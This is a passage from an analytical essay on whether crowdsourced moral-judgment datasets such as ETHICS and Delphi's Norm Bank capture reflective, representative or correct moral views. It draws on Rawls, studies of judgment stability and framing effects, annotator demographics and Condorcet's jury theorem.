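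Asking about criteria raised agreement only when annotators had detailed criteria to apply. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. Posts that divided the personal group also tended to divide the short-definition group, which fits this inference. If people who label moral scenarios also fall back on their own views, the commonsense labels in ETHICS are closer to personal opinion than the phrase "commonsense morality" suggests. High agreement in the group with guidelines does not show that its members shared an opinion, because they agreed on how to apply a rule that some of them may have thought mistaken.

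Agreement can stay the same while the verdicts shift, and Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found such shifts in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. One group of annotators said whether each feature was present in a photo or comment, without seeing the code. Another group saw the code and said whether the photo or comment broke it. For each code, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 photos or comments.

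A meal breaks the code if and only if it has a banned feature. But the factual answers from one group implied more violations than the other group found when judging violations directly. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63.3 per cent of the meals whose features were in dispute.

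Small errors could add up to part of the gap. If a meal has none of three features and an annotator wrongly ticks each one 10 per cent of the time, the meal has a $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27$ per cent chance of getting at least one tick. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged violations also marked features, and they marked 11 of the 12 less often than the factual group did. Telling the factual group what the judgment was for didn't remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm the person they are judging.

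The Norm Bank contains this kind of conversion, which turns labels for offensive posts into verdicts on the act of posting them. If people respond to posts as they did to meals and pets, these verdicts are harsher than the ones people would have given if they had been asked about the act itself.

Better wording also cannot fully separate opinion from convention, because people's opinions depend partly on what they believe is normal. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told participants how common various behaviours were. Participants then rated the common ones as more moral than before and the uncommon ones as less moral. Their views of what is moral for other people changed more than their views of what is moral for themselves, and judgments about fairness and convention changed more than judgments about harm. An annotator's sincere opinion about splitting a restaurant bill may therefore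 reflect a good deal of convention, though this is less likely for an opinion about kicking a dog.

### Do paid annotators say what they think?

Even when a question clearly asks for personal opinion, a crowdworker may give the answer that the researcher seems to want. Researchers can reject work done on Mechanical Turk, and rejections make it harder for workers to get later jobs. Ziems and colleagues, for example, hired only people with at least 98 per cent of their past work accepted. They also gave a qualification test and wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues used a qualification test and many reference examples. These sensible precautions against careless work also teach workers which answers the researchers consider good.

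A vegan annotator who gets the item about roasting a supermarket chicken may think it is wrong but suspect, from the reference examples she has seen, that answering "wrong" will look like a mistake. She may click "not wrong" in case her pay depends on agreeing with the majority, even if it doesn't. People who write items for ETHICS have a further reason to think about others' opinions. The researchers discard items on which other workers disagree, so writers who want to produce usable scenarios have to predict what those workers will condemn.

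No one knows how much this distorts the labels. It can't matter much for kicking a dog, where the honest answer is also the safe one. To measure it elsewhere, a researcher could randomly assign workers to three groups that judge the same contested items. One group would be guaranteed anonymity and full payment whatever they answer, another would get a bonus for matching the majority, and the third would work on the usual terms. If workers on the usual terms answer like the bonus group and differently from the anonymous group, the labels mostly record what workers expect others to say.

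Another option is an old survey method called randomised response, which gives people cover for unpopular answers. Each annotator secretly tosses a coin, clicks "wrong" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a single click what that person thinks. If a share $q$ of annotators honestly consider the act wrong, the share who click "wrong" will be

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2p - 1.$$

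If 40 per cent call the roast chicken wrong when asked in the usual way, and 75 per cent click "wrong" after tossing the coin, then $q$ is 50 per cent, and about one annotator in ten had been hiding an objection. At that level of $q$, the method needs three times as many annotators as the usual question to get an equally precise estimate. It also relies on people following the instructions.

Forum voters don't have to please an employer, so their verdicts may be less cautious than a crowdworker's, but the votes they can already see may still sway them.

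### Three questions about the same items

To find out which target a model's verdicts follow, a researcher could put three questions about each item to separate groups of people: "Is this normal where you live?", "Would most people there condemn it?" and "Do you think it is wrong?" Separate groups are better because someone who answers all three in a row may adjust one answer to fit another. Here are invented majority answers for two items:

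| | Going to the supermarket in pyjamas | Reading a sleeping boyfriend's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Is it normal? | No | Yes |
| Would most people condemn it? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you think it is wrong? | No | Yes |

The researcher then asks a model whether each act is wrong. A model that treats whatever is abnormal as wrong will label the pyjamas wrong but not the reading of messages. One that predicts disapproval will label both wrong, and one that follows people's own opinions will label only the reading of messages wrong. People do sometimes expect more disapproval than there is, as in the pyjamas example. Bursztyn and colleagues found this among the Saudi men they studied.

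An ordinary agreement score would hardly register these differences. Take 1,000 items, of which 900 get the same verdict on all three questions. In the other 100, two questions give one verdict and the third gives the opposite. Let the odd one out be normality in 50 cases, expected condemnation in 20 and personal opinion in 30. If the answer key consists of personal opinions, three models that each follow one target perfectly will score as follows:

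| What the model follows | Score on all 1,000 items | Score on the 100 divergent items |
|---|---|---|
| People's own opinions | 100% | 100% |
| Expected condemnation | 95% | 50% |
| Normality | 92% | 20% |

The 2025 models scored 92 to 96 per cent on the commonsense part of ETHICS with their best prompts. In this example, a model could score in that range by predicting disapproval, and nearly reach it just by knowing what is normal. Filtering for agreement makes the problem worse, because it probably removes many of the divergent items.

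Some apparent divergence will be noise. If 70 per cent of people think an act is wrong and two separate panels of five answer the same question about it, their majority verdicts will differ about 27 per cent of the time. The researcher therefore needs many more than five people per question, and should ask two groups one of the questions in identical wording to see how often their majorities differ.

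The model should answer all three questions as well as the plain one. Suppose it correctly reports that most people would expect disapproval of the pyjamas and that most see nothing wrong with them, but calls the trip wrong when asked for a plain verdict. It evidently has the information about people's opinions and isn't using it. A model that also gets the question about opinions wrong has a different problem, and might improve with better data about what people think.

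## Would the annotators keep their judgments after reflection?

An annotator can give a sincere opinion that they formed in a few seconds, after reading two sentences and with more items left to label. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on verdicts of this kind, but they say that the moral philosopher John Rawls foreshadowed their method in 1951. If they are right, crowdworkers' labels may be closer to the values people would hold after reflection than the working conditions suggest.

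### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests. He modeled his approach on inductive logic, where logicians look for rules of evidence by studying the inferences that careful investigators already accept. Rawls proposed to look for moral principles by studying the verdicts of people we would trust to judge our own disputes.

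Rawls calls these people *competent judges* and gives them four characteristics. They need no more than normal intelligence. They know what an average person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. They are reasonable, meaning they look for considerations on both sides, will reconsider an opinion given new evidence or arguments, and try to allow for their own prejudices. Finally, they understand the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and weigh each one as carefully as if it were their own. Competence does not depend on the conclusions a judge reaches. If Rawls had defined competent judges as people who accept certain principles, he could not have used their judgments to support those principles.

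Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened, uninformed or unsure, so Rawls uses only their *considered judgments*, which must meet seven further conditions. He then looks for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who deliberately applied them to those same judgments, case by case. The principles must be in ordinary language, and the fewer the better.

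Fitting the judgments is only the first of four tests for a principle. Competent judges should also come to accept it after open criticism and discussion, and it should help settle cases that had divided or puzzled them. Finally, people should keep the principle when it conflicts with some of their considered judgments. Rawls observes that people often blame someone for character traits that person could not have changed even by choosing to. When told that this breaks the rule against such blame, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

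### Does Delphi follow it?

Jiang and colleagues describe Rawls's idea as presenting a variety of scenarios to various people and analysing their judgments for common patterns. That leaves out most of what he required. The labels in the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, meet some of his seven conditions better than others:

| Rawls's condition | Labels in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear from giving the verdict | Doubtful, because rejected work can cost a worker pay and future jobs |
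| The judge has nothing to gain from the decision | Largely met, because workers have no stake in the scenario |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one | Mostly familiar and easy, but often invented |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a hearing | Not met, because workers see a sentence or two, usually from one side |
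| The judge feels certain | Unclear: ETHICS writers aimed for clear cases, but the labels don't record certainty |
| Competent judges agree, and do so at different times | Half met in ETHICS, where at least four of five workers agreed, but on a single occasion |
| The judge did not derive the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Probably met in ETHICS |

Most of the workers would pass Rawls's test of intelligence, but they had no chance to show they would reconsider a verdict after hearing an objection. The qualification tests may also introduce the circularity Rawls wanted to avoid, because a test that rewards the moral verdicts researchers expect selects judges by their conclusions.

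Most of the Norm Bank is also unsuited to Rawls's method, because it comes from the general rules of thumb in Social Chemistry. Rawls wanted to collect verdicts on particular cases first and use them to test principles. A label copied from the rule "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" can't be used to test that rule.

The largest gap is at the next stage. Delphi computes its verdicts using billions of numerical parameters, but it gives people no principle in ordinary language that they could criticise, apply to a new dispute or weigh against their own judgments. Rawls's last three tests therefore cannot be applied.

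Jiang and colleagues' approach has some support in Rawls, who trusted ordinary intelligence, preferred everyday cases to difficult ones, and called explication an empirical inquiry. They also acknowledge that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium", the method Rawls named in his later work, and present Delphi as a foundation for systems that might. But they credit this later work with the idea that principles can correct popular judgments, which was already in the fourth of his 1951 tests. Delphi resembles an early step of the 1951 procedure, using much less careful judgments than Rawls had in mind.

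### Letting judgments and principles correct each other

To reach *reflective equilibrium*, a person compares their judgments about cases with the principles that seem to govern them and any relevant broader theories, and keeps revising whichever seems least credible until they all fit together.

Suppose an annotator condemns the lie about the dead plants, sees nothing wrong in telling a mother with dementia that her late husband is at the shops, and believes that lying is always wrong. She can't keep all three views. She might decide that lying is wrong only when it serves the liar, which fits both cases. Then she thinks of a doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient distress. Her new principle allows this, but she is sure that the patient should have known, so she revises the principle again.

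Sometimes the annotator gives up the judgment instead. She may believe that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a small pleasure, and find that she can no longer call eating the roast chicken "not wrong" once she learns how the chicken lived.

Jiang and colleagues built two extensions of Delphi to add some top-down correction. For Delphi+, they collected new crowd judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration. This reduced the share of human-rights statements that the system rejected for some group, such as poor people, from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Delphi-Hybrid combines Delphi's verdicts with ten fixed moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and searches for the answer that best satisfies all the constraints. This makes the system more consistent and can catch absurdities such as approving of genocide that creates jobs. But no annotator sees the conflicts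 between a verdict and a rule and decides which to give up, so we still don't know what the annotators would think on reflection.

On the *ideal-advisor view*, by contrast, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. The philosopher Peter Railton defended a version of this view in the 1980s. In the chicken dinner example, the advisor would know about the broiler shed, the family's finances and everything else that matters. But nobody can interview this advisor, and knowing everything might change a person so much that it is unclear why we should take their advice. A real annotator could at least begin the process of reflective equilibrium.

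### Would they say the same a week later?

A first question is whether people keep their moral judgments for a week without being asked to reflect on them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

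The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the six dilemmas, and 54 per cent of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

These changes would be less troubling if people had found better reasons after thinking again. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed 241 of the participants the dilemmas a third time. Only 16 per cent said that thinking about or discussing a dilemma had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes between the first two rounds. Those who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again, whereas a change made for a good reason should usually last.

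People's judgments on these dilemmas don't seem to be unstable just because the dilemmas are gruesome and deliberately difficult. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's responses to general moral statements were about as stable as their judgments on such dilemmas.

Difficulty does affect consistency, however. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions of 60 choices, with six choices repeated twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight features favoured one patient, and significantly less so when the features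 were more evenly split.

Twenty per cent is worse than it sounds, because even someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their own most common answer only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time over six to ten repetitions. Their most common answer would simply be whichever side came up more often. The rate may also be higher in the general population, since more than two-thirds of the people who began the study failed an attention check or did not complete three sessions.

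Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person gives different answers to the same question. They want it to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention, but the choices alone don't show what caused a change. For example, some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been looking for a quicker way through the task.

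Random changes of this sort affect a majority label much less than an individual's verdict. If 14 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts differ between two occasions purely by chance, each verdict has about an 8 per cent chance of differing from the person's settled view. When five such people all consider an act wrong, at least three of them will answer otherwise only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the majority label can be quite reliable in clear cases like this.

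### Order, wording and expertise

A panel doesn't protect against an influence that pushes all its members in the same direction. The order in which people read moral cases can be such an influence, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and non-philosophers.

A follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection would help. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, a character diverts the boxcar to a track where it kills one person. In the other, the character either pushes someone into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor.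 Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

The share of participants who rated diverting and pushing as equally good or bad was 24 per cent when the diversion case came first and 45 per cent when the pushing case came first. Reflection changed some verdicts, since fewer people in the reflection group rated their two cases equally (39 per cent, against 54 per cent in the other group). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it made people less sensitive to order. Expertise did not make people less sensitive to order either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the cases equally in one order and 56 per cent in the other.

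Wording had an even larger effect. The participants also chose between a sure way to save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all of them. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options gave the number who would die, but only 32 per cent did when the same options gave the number who would be saved.

Fifteen seconds is little time to reflect, although people in the reflection group typically spent about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, twice as long as the other participants. Many of the philosophers had also been thinking about such cases for years. Two in five said they already had a stable opinion about them, yet their judgments were no less sensitive to order. These results make it less likely that simply telling annotators to take their time would elicit their reflective values.

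Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from similar experiments. If 88 per cent of people make a certain judgment after reading cases in one order and 66 per cent make it after reading them in the other, she estimates that order changes the judgment of 22 per cent of people and that the other 78 per cent would have answered the same way in either order. Across the studies that found an effect, an average of about 80 per cent would have kept their judgment. She expects smaller effects on everyday questions about which people have strong views, though she notes that researchers still need to confirm this.

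Her method gives only a lower limit on how many people change their judgments. If order moved 30 of every 100 people one way and 8 the other, the totals would differ by 22 even though 38 had changed. For this sort of reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that studies comparing separate groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and that researchers also need to show the different versions to the same people.

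For majority labels, though, only the net shift matters. A shift of 20 points would leave the label unchanged if it reduced a majority from 95 to 75 per cent, but would flip it if the majority started at 60 per cent and fell to 40. Order and wording are therefore a serious worry for divisive forum disputes like those in SCRUPLES, and a much smaller one for the short items in ETHICS, most of which were written to be clear.

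### Clear cases as a starting point

We also have a philosophical reason not to dismiss quick verdicts on clear cases. Anyone who reflects has to start with some judgments they haven't yet reflected on, or they would have nothing to test a principle against, and "kicking a dog for fun is wrong" is a better starting point than most theories. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls against critics who accused him of subjectivism, and argues that some appeal to moral consensus is inescapable.

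But a starting point can be mistaken even if it is stable and widely shared. An annotator might call the roast chicken "not wrong" every week for a year, with complete confidence and the agreement of everyone she knows, because she believes that farmers treat chickens well. Her judgment would count as perfectly stable in a test-retest study, and the item would pass a filter for agreement. Only new information about the farm could show whether her judgment depended on a false belief. Annotators would probably keep most of their labels on clear cases after reflection, but this is a guess that few of those labels depend on false beliefs, and the studies of stability and framing don't test it.

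### Collecting reflective judgments

To collect reflective judgments, researchers would have to give annotators the relevant facts, time to think, the best arguments against their first judgment, and more than one chance to answer. Some recent studies include some of these.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to testing this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They use MoralMoments, a set of 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that ETHICS and SCRUPLES also used. In their experiment, 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas and stated their confidence, then judged them again a little later. In between, some saw how forum users had divided, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group saw neither and selected topics for each dilemma instead.

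In the control group, 5.3 per cent of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Among people who saw how the forum had divided, 15.9 per cent of judgments weakened. The figure was 27.3 per cent for those in the minority and 7.9 per cent for those in the majority. About 84 per cent of judgments did not weaken after people saw the division, even though most of the dilemmas were chosen because they split the forum fairly evenly.

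But the participants saw no arguments or new facts. People who learn that most others disagree with them may have a good reason to think again, but they don't learn what they have overlooked. Some of the participants who changed their answers may have reflected, and others may have just gone along with the majority. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the revised judgments were any better.

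Researchers can easily add arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged two trolley dilemmas, read a counterargument written by GPT-4o, and judged again. The researchers prepared counterarguments to both possible answers in advance, so everyone read an objection to their own view and people with the same view read the same text. The same design would work for everyday items, preferably with people who hold each view checking that the case for it is fair. Someone who changes their answer after reading a fluent objection may just have given in to it, so the researcher should also show them a reply and ask again some weeks later.

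A comparison group should answer on the same dates without receiving any facts or arguments. If 12 per cent of verdicts change in the group that reflects and 10 per cent in the comparison group, most of the changes in the first group could be ordinary inconsistency. The evidence that reflection changed verdicts would be more convincing if people who learned about the broiler shed changed their verdicts mostly in one direction and still held the new ones a month later. The order of the arguments should also be randomised, given how much order affected even the ethics professors.

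This would cost far more than collecting quick labels. Chen and colleagues paid roughly £8.40 an hour. At that rate, having 50 people spend half an hour on each of 1,000 items would cost about £210,000 in wages, and doing the same for all 130,000 examples in ETHICS would cost about £27 million. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether to trust the existing labels could start with a random sample of 200 clear items, for about £42,000. If reflection reversed none of those majority labels, the researcher could be 95 per cent confident that it would reverse fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the labels on the other clear items.

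## Whose majority is it, and is it evidence of what is right?

Even if reflection changed none of those 200 labels, they would still record only the views of the people the researchers happened to hire. Other people might reflect just as carefully and reach different verdicts.

### Who the annotators were

Hendrycks and colleagues collected ETHICS from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Jiang and colleagues say the judgments in the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They had no direct access to these annotators and relied on what the makers of the source datasets had reported.

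In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in the first Delphi paper, but found no evidence in it that the annotators varied in age, gender or background. The later journal version concedes that the annotators came from a limited part of the population.

The most detailed demographic figures cover a small part of Social Chemistry, the Norm Bank's largest source. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) obtained the demographics of 100 people who had annotated 400 of Social Chemistry's rules of thumb. All lived in the US, 83 gave their race as white only, 62 had a bachelor's degree and 11 were 50 or older. Each of these rules had 50 annotators, but most of the other 292,000 or so had only one, so they have no majority label.

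### The same items in India

Hendrycks and colleagues checked some of their labels by having ten English-speaking crowdworkers from India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set. The majority vote matched the original label on 93.9 per cent of items. In the body of the paper, they say this suggests some disagreement between cultures about the ground truth, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches came from misunderstandings, including of idioms.

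It is hard to choose between these explanations. Any new panel would fail to match some labels, and the paper reports no new panel of ten Americans for comparison. It also doesn't report asking the Indian workers to explain their answers, which would have quickly revealed any misread idiom.

The check also covers only examples that English speakers in three countries thought to write, after other workers had filtered them for agreement. Jiang and colleagues mention that people in India and Sri Lanka consider eating with the left hand unclean and offensive, but Delphi labeled it normal. An American asked to describe something clearly wrong is unlikely to think of that example.

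Claude Sonnet 4 also matched 93.9 per cent of the commonsense labels in the 2025 tests by Thomas and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 matched 96.0 per cent. Even if the items had been the same, which they probably were not, we would conclude that GPT-4.1 was better than ten Indian adults voting together at predicting the verdicts of English speakers in three Western countries. Hardly anyone would conclude that it understands right and wrong better than they do. There seems to be no reason for the same score to mean more when there is no Indian panel to compare it with.

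### Whose views the systems reproduce

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to compare people's moral outlooks, rewritten as statements for it to accept or reject. On one, its answers favoured personal autonomy over religion or community. On another, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. On a third, it accepted every statement that treated everyone's welfare as equally important, and none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect the moral views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the sort of people who probably labelled most of its data.

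Delphi's judgments fit its annotators' likely politics less closely than this suggests. None of the source datasets recorded the annotators' politics, so Fraser and colleagues infer them from general studies of Mechanical Turk, which find that Democrats are overrepresented. Delphi also condemned all five of the disgusting but harmless acts they tried, including a family eating its dead dog, although people whose ethics centre on autonomy tend to tolerate such acts. It called 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Human raters had given such breaches an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Young liberals don't usually consider them immoral, but a system trained on etiquette and ethics together might well give answers that suggest they are.

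An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" when asked about abortion, and a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal. Either answer leaves out the view of a very large group. The reversal presumably came from changes the developers made between versions, so their choices shaped Delphi's verdicts as well as the annotators' choices.

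In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,096 online volunteers from 87 countries, who took part to see how their answers compared with other people's. Of these, 612 rated how acceptable the behaviour was in 300 examples from Social Chemistry. The researchers averaged the ratings within each demographic group and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and with the answers of Delphi and GPT-4.

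| Participants | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

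Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and both models align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. There is reason for caution about the seemingly large gaps between countries, because the English-speaking average rests on about 28 ratings per example and the Latin American average on about one. A single rating is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when two groups think alike.

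The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Agreement between English-speaking participants was 0.51 on a measure related to kappa. If we treat that as the reliability of one rating, the average of 28 ratings has a reliability of about 0.97. With only one rating per example, the English-speaking group's own correlation with the labels would be about

$$0.76 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.51}{0.97}} \approx 0.55,$$

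which is close to the figure for African and Islamic countries. The gap between white participants (0.73) and Black participants (0.61) may have the same cause, because white participants gave nearly seven times as many ratings. The comparison by native language is sturdier, since both groups are large. Correcting for noise in the same way gives about 0.77 for native English speakers and 0.68 for everyone else. Some of that difference could again be misunderstood English. The researchers also took account of how controversial the examples were when selecting them, so groups probably differ less on clear items like those in ETHICS.

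Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to estimate what portion of people would agree with each of the 400 rules, and compared the answers with the most common estimate in each demographic group. Every model came closest to people who had never married and had no children. Nine came closest to those aged 18 to 29, and eight to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. But only 15 annotators were in that income bracket, and each rule went to about half of the annotators, so that group's most common answer could depend on seven or eight people. Agreement among the annotators was also no better than chance. The sample is too small to establish the age and income patterns, though they may be real.

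### A test with no vote behind it

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that didn't come from a crowd. They turned the declaration into 38 templates, such as one stating that a given group has the right to own property, and filled in each with 213 identities, including women and homeless people, to produce 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone has every right in the declaration, and counted any disagreement from Delphi as evidence of bias.

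Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105. The rate was about 6 per cent for socioeconomic groups, such as poor people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that each group *should* have the right, the failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent, or about 16 statements.

The drop suggests that many of the failures came from ambiguity in the statements. A person who denies that North Koreans have the right to choose their government may be describing a situation they deplore. The remaining failures are harder to excuse. Jiang and colleagues blame biases in the data, which is plausible, but they don't report how annotators would have answered the same statements, so we can't tell whether the annotators held these views or the model's answers had some other source.

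In this test, the researchers chose the right answers based on their own convictions. If most annotators had favored denying homeless people some right, the researchers would presumably have called the annotators biased too, and they warn elsewhere that crowdworkers can share prejudices. So they don't treat a majority as the final word on what is right, which leaves open whether it is any evidence at all.

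### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument that it can be comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his *jury theorem* in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has a probability $p$ of choosing it. The chance that the majority of $n$ voters is right is $M_n(p)$, the formula used earlier to calculate ceilings, except that $p$ is now a voter's chance of being *right* and not the share who say "wrong". For five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it gives

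$$0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) \approx 0.68.$$

More judges help, provided that each is right more than half the time:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | about 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | about 2% |

If the theorem applied to moral datasets, the majority label from enough annotators would be excellent evidence of what is right, even if each annotator were right only slightly more than half the time. But the same mathematics produces the bottom row, where each judge is right 40 per cent of the time and the majority of 101 judges is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. To know which row we are in, we would have to check annotators' verdicts against the right answers, and having those answers would make the vote unnecessary.

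The theorem also assumes there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. Methods that infer a hidden truth from annotators' votes assume the same thing. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can't use the theorem to show that a majority has found one.

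A moral realist, who accepts that assumption, still needs the votes to be independent. People who grew up in the same country have heard the same stories, had similar lessons and learned to find the same things disgusting. If their upbringing misled one of them about a question, it probably misled the others too, and polling more of them won't cancel out the mistake.

Suppose that upbringing helps with 70 per cent of moral questions, so that each annotator is right about these 78 per cent of the time. It misleads on the other 30 per cent, where each is right only 18 per cent of the time. Overall, each annotator is still right 60 per cent of the time:

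$$0.7(0.78) + 0.3(0.18) = 0.546 + 0.054 = 0.6.$$

With 101 annotators, the majority will be right about nearly all the questions of the first kind and wrong about nearly all those of the second. It is therefore right about 70 per cent of the time, well short of 98, and adding a thousand more annotators wouldn't change that. With panels of five, about 66 per cent of majority labels would be right. Keeping just the items on which at least four annotators agree, as ETHICS does, would raise this only to about 67 per cent, because annotators agree just as readily on the mistakes they were brought up with.

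In a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and their competence are fundamentally in tension. The example gives some idea of why. Once we know which kind of question the annotators face, we can treat their votes as independent, but we can no longer assume that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

Agreement is better evidence of what is right when it comes from people with different upbringings. This is a reason to take the Indian relabelling seriously, since ten more Americans would have added much less. Jiang and colleagues point to research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and they are optimistic that people widely agree on some matters. But people in different countries can still share a source of error. An annotator in Mumbai and one in Ohio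 may have very different upbringings, but if both eat chicken, both have a reason to label the roast dinner "not wrong".

### When the majority is prejudiced

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject the comparison between moral judgment and the wisdom of crowds. They recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight, which can be checked with a scale. They argue that morality has no single answer that anyone could verify in this way, so averaging people's judgments wrongly treats it as a measurable quantity.

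They also argue that a system trained on such averages implicitly treats the average view as the correct one. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is present in much of Europe and held by most people in some areas. A model trained on judgments from such an area could learn the prejudice and output it as a moral judgment.

Suppose a test scores models by their agreement with the majority label, and four of five local annotators answer "not wrong" to the item "I turned down a family for my flat because they were Roma." A model that has learned the local prejudice gets the point, and a model that answers "wrong" does not. If the test has enough items like this, the more prejudiced model will get the higher score for moral judgment.

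Talat and colleagues add that societies change their moral views through argument and dissent. They cite past justifications of slavery, and quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next. If a dataset had been built from majority labels in a slaveholding society in 1800, abolitionists could have scored poorly on it for disagreeing. Talat and colleagues call a moral system derived from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

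Their case against averages is strong, but it depends on some moral claims being better than others. They say they believe discrimination against Roma people is unethical, whatever the local majority thinks. That is consistent with their remarks about the ox, because a claim can be well supported even if no instrument can verify it. But it means they can object only to moral answer keys justified by a vote, not to all of them.

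### Describing without endorsing

Jiang and colleagues reply that they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, "without necessarily endorsing" them, and that they designed Delphi to predict such judgments, not to prescribe moral truth. They add that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to anyone's decisions. A pollster who reports that most people in a town dislike their Roma neighbours has done nothing wrong, and may have helped those neighbours.

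Talat and colleagues answer that a system which produces moral verdicts can't avoid being normative, because a moral judgment says how things ought to be. I think this depends on how the output is worded. "Most US crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a description that someone could check. Delphi usually answered "It's wrong", which doesn't let a user know that the answer is meant as a forecast of a poll. Delphi's researchers could have avoided most of this objection by changing the wording.

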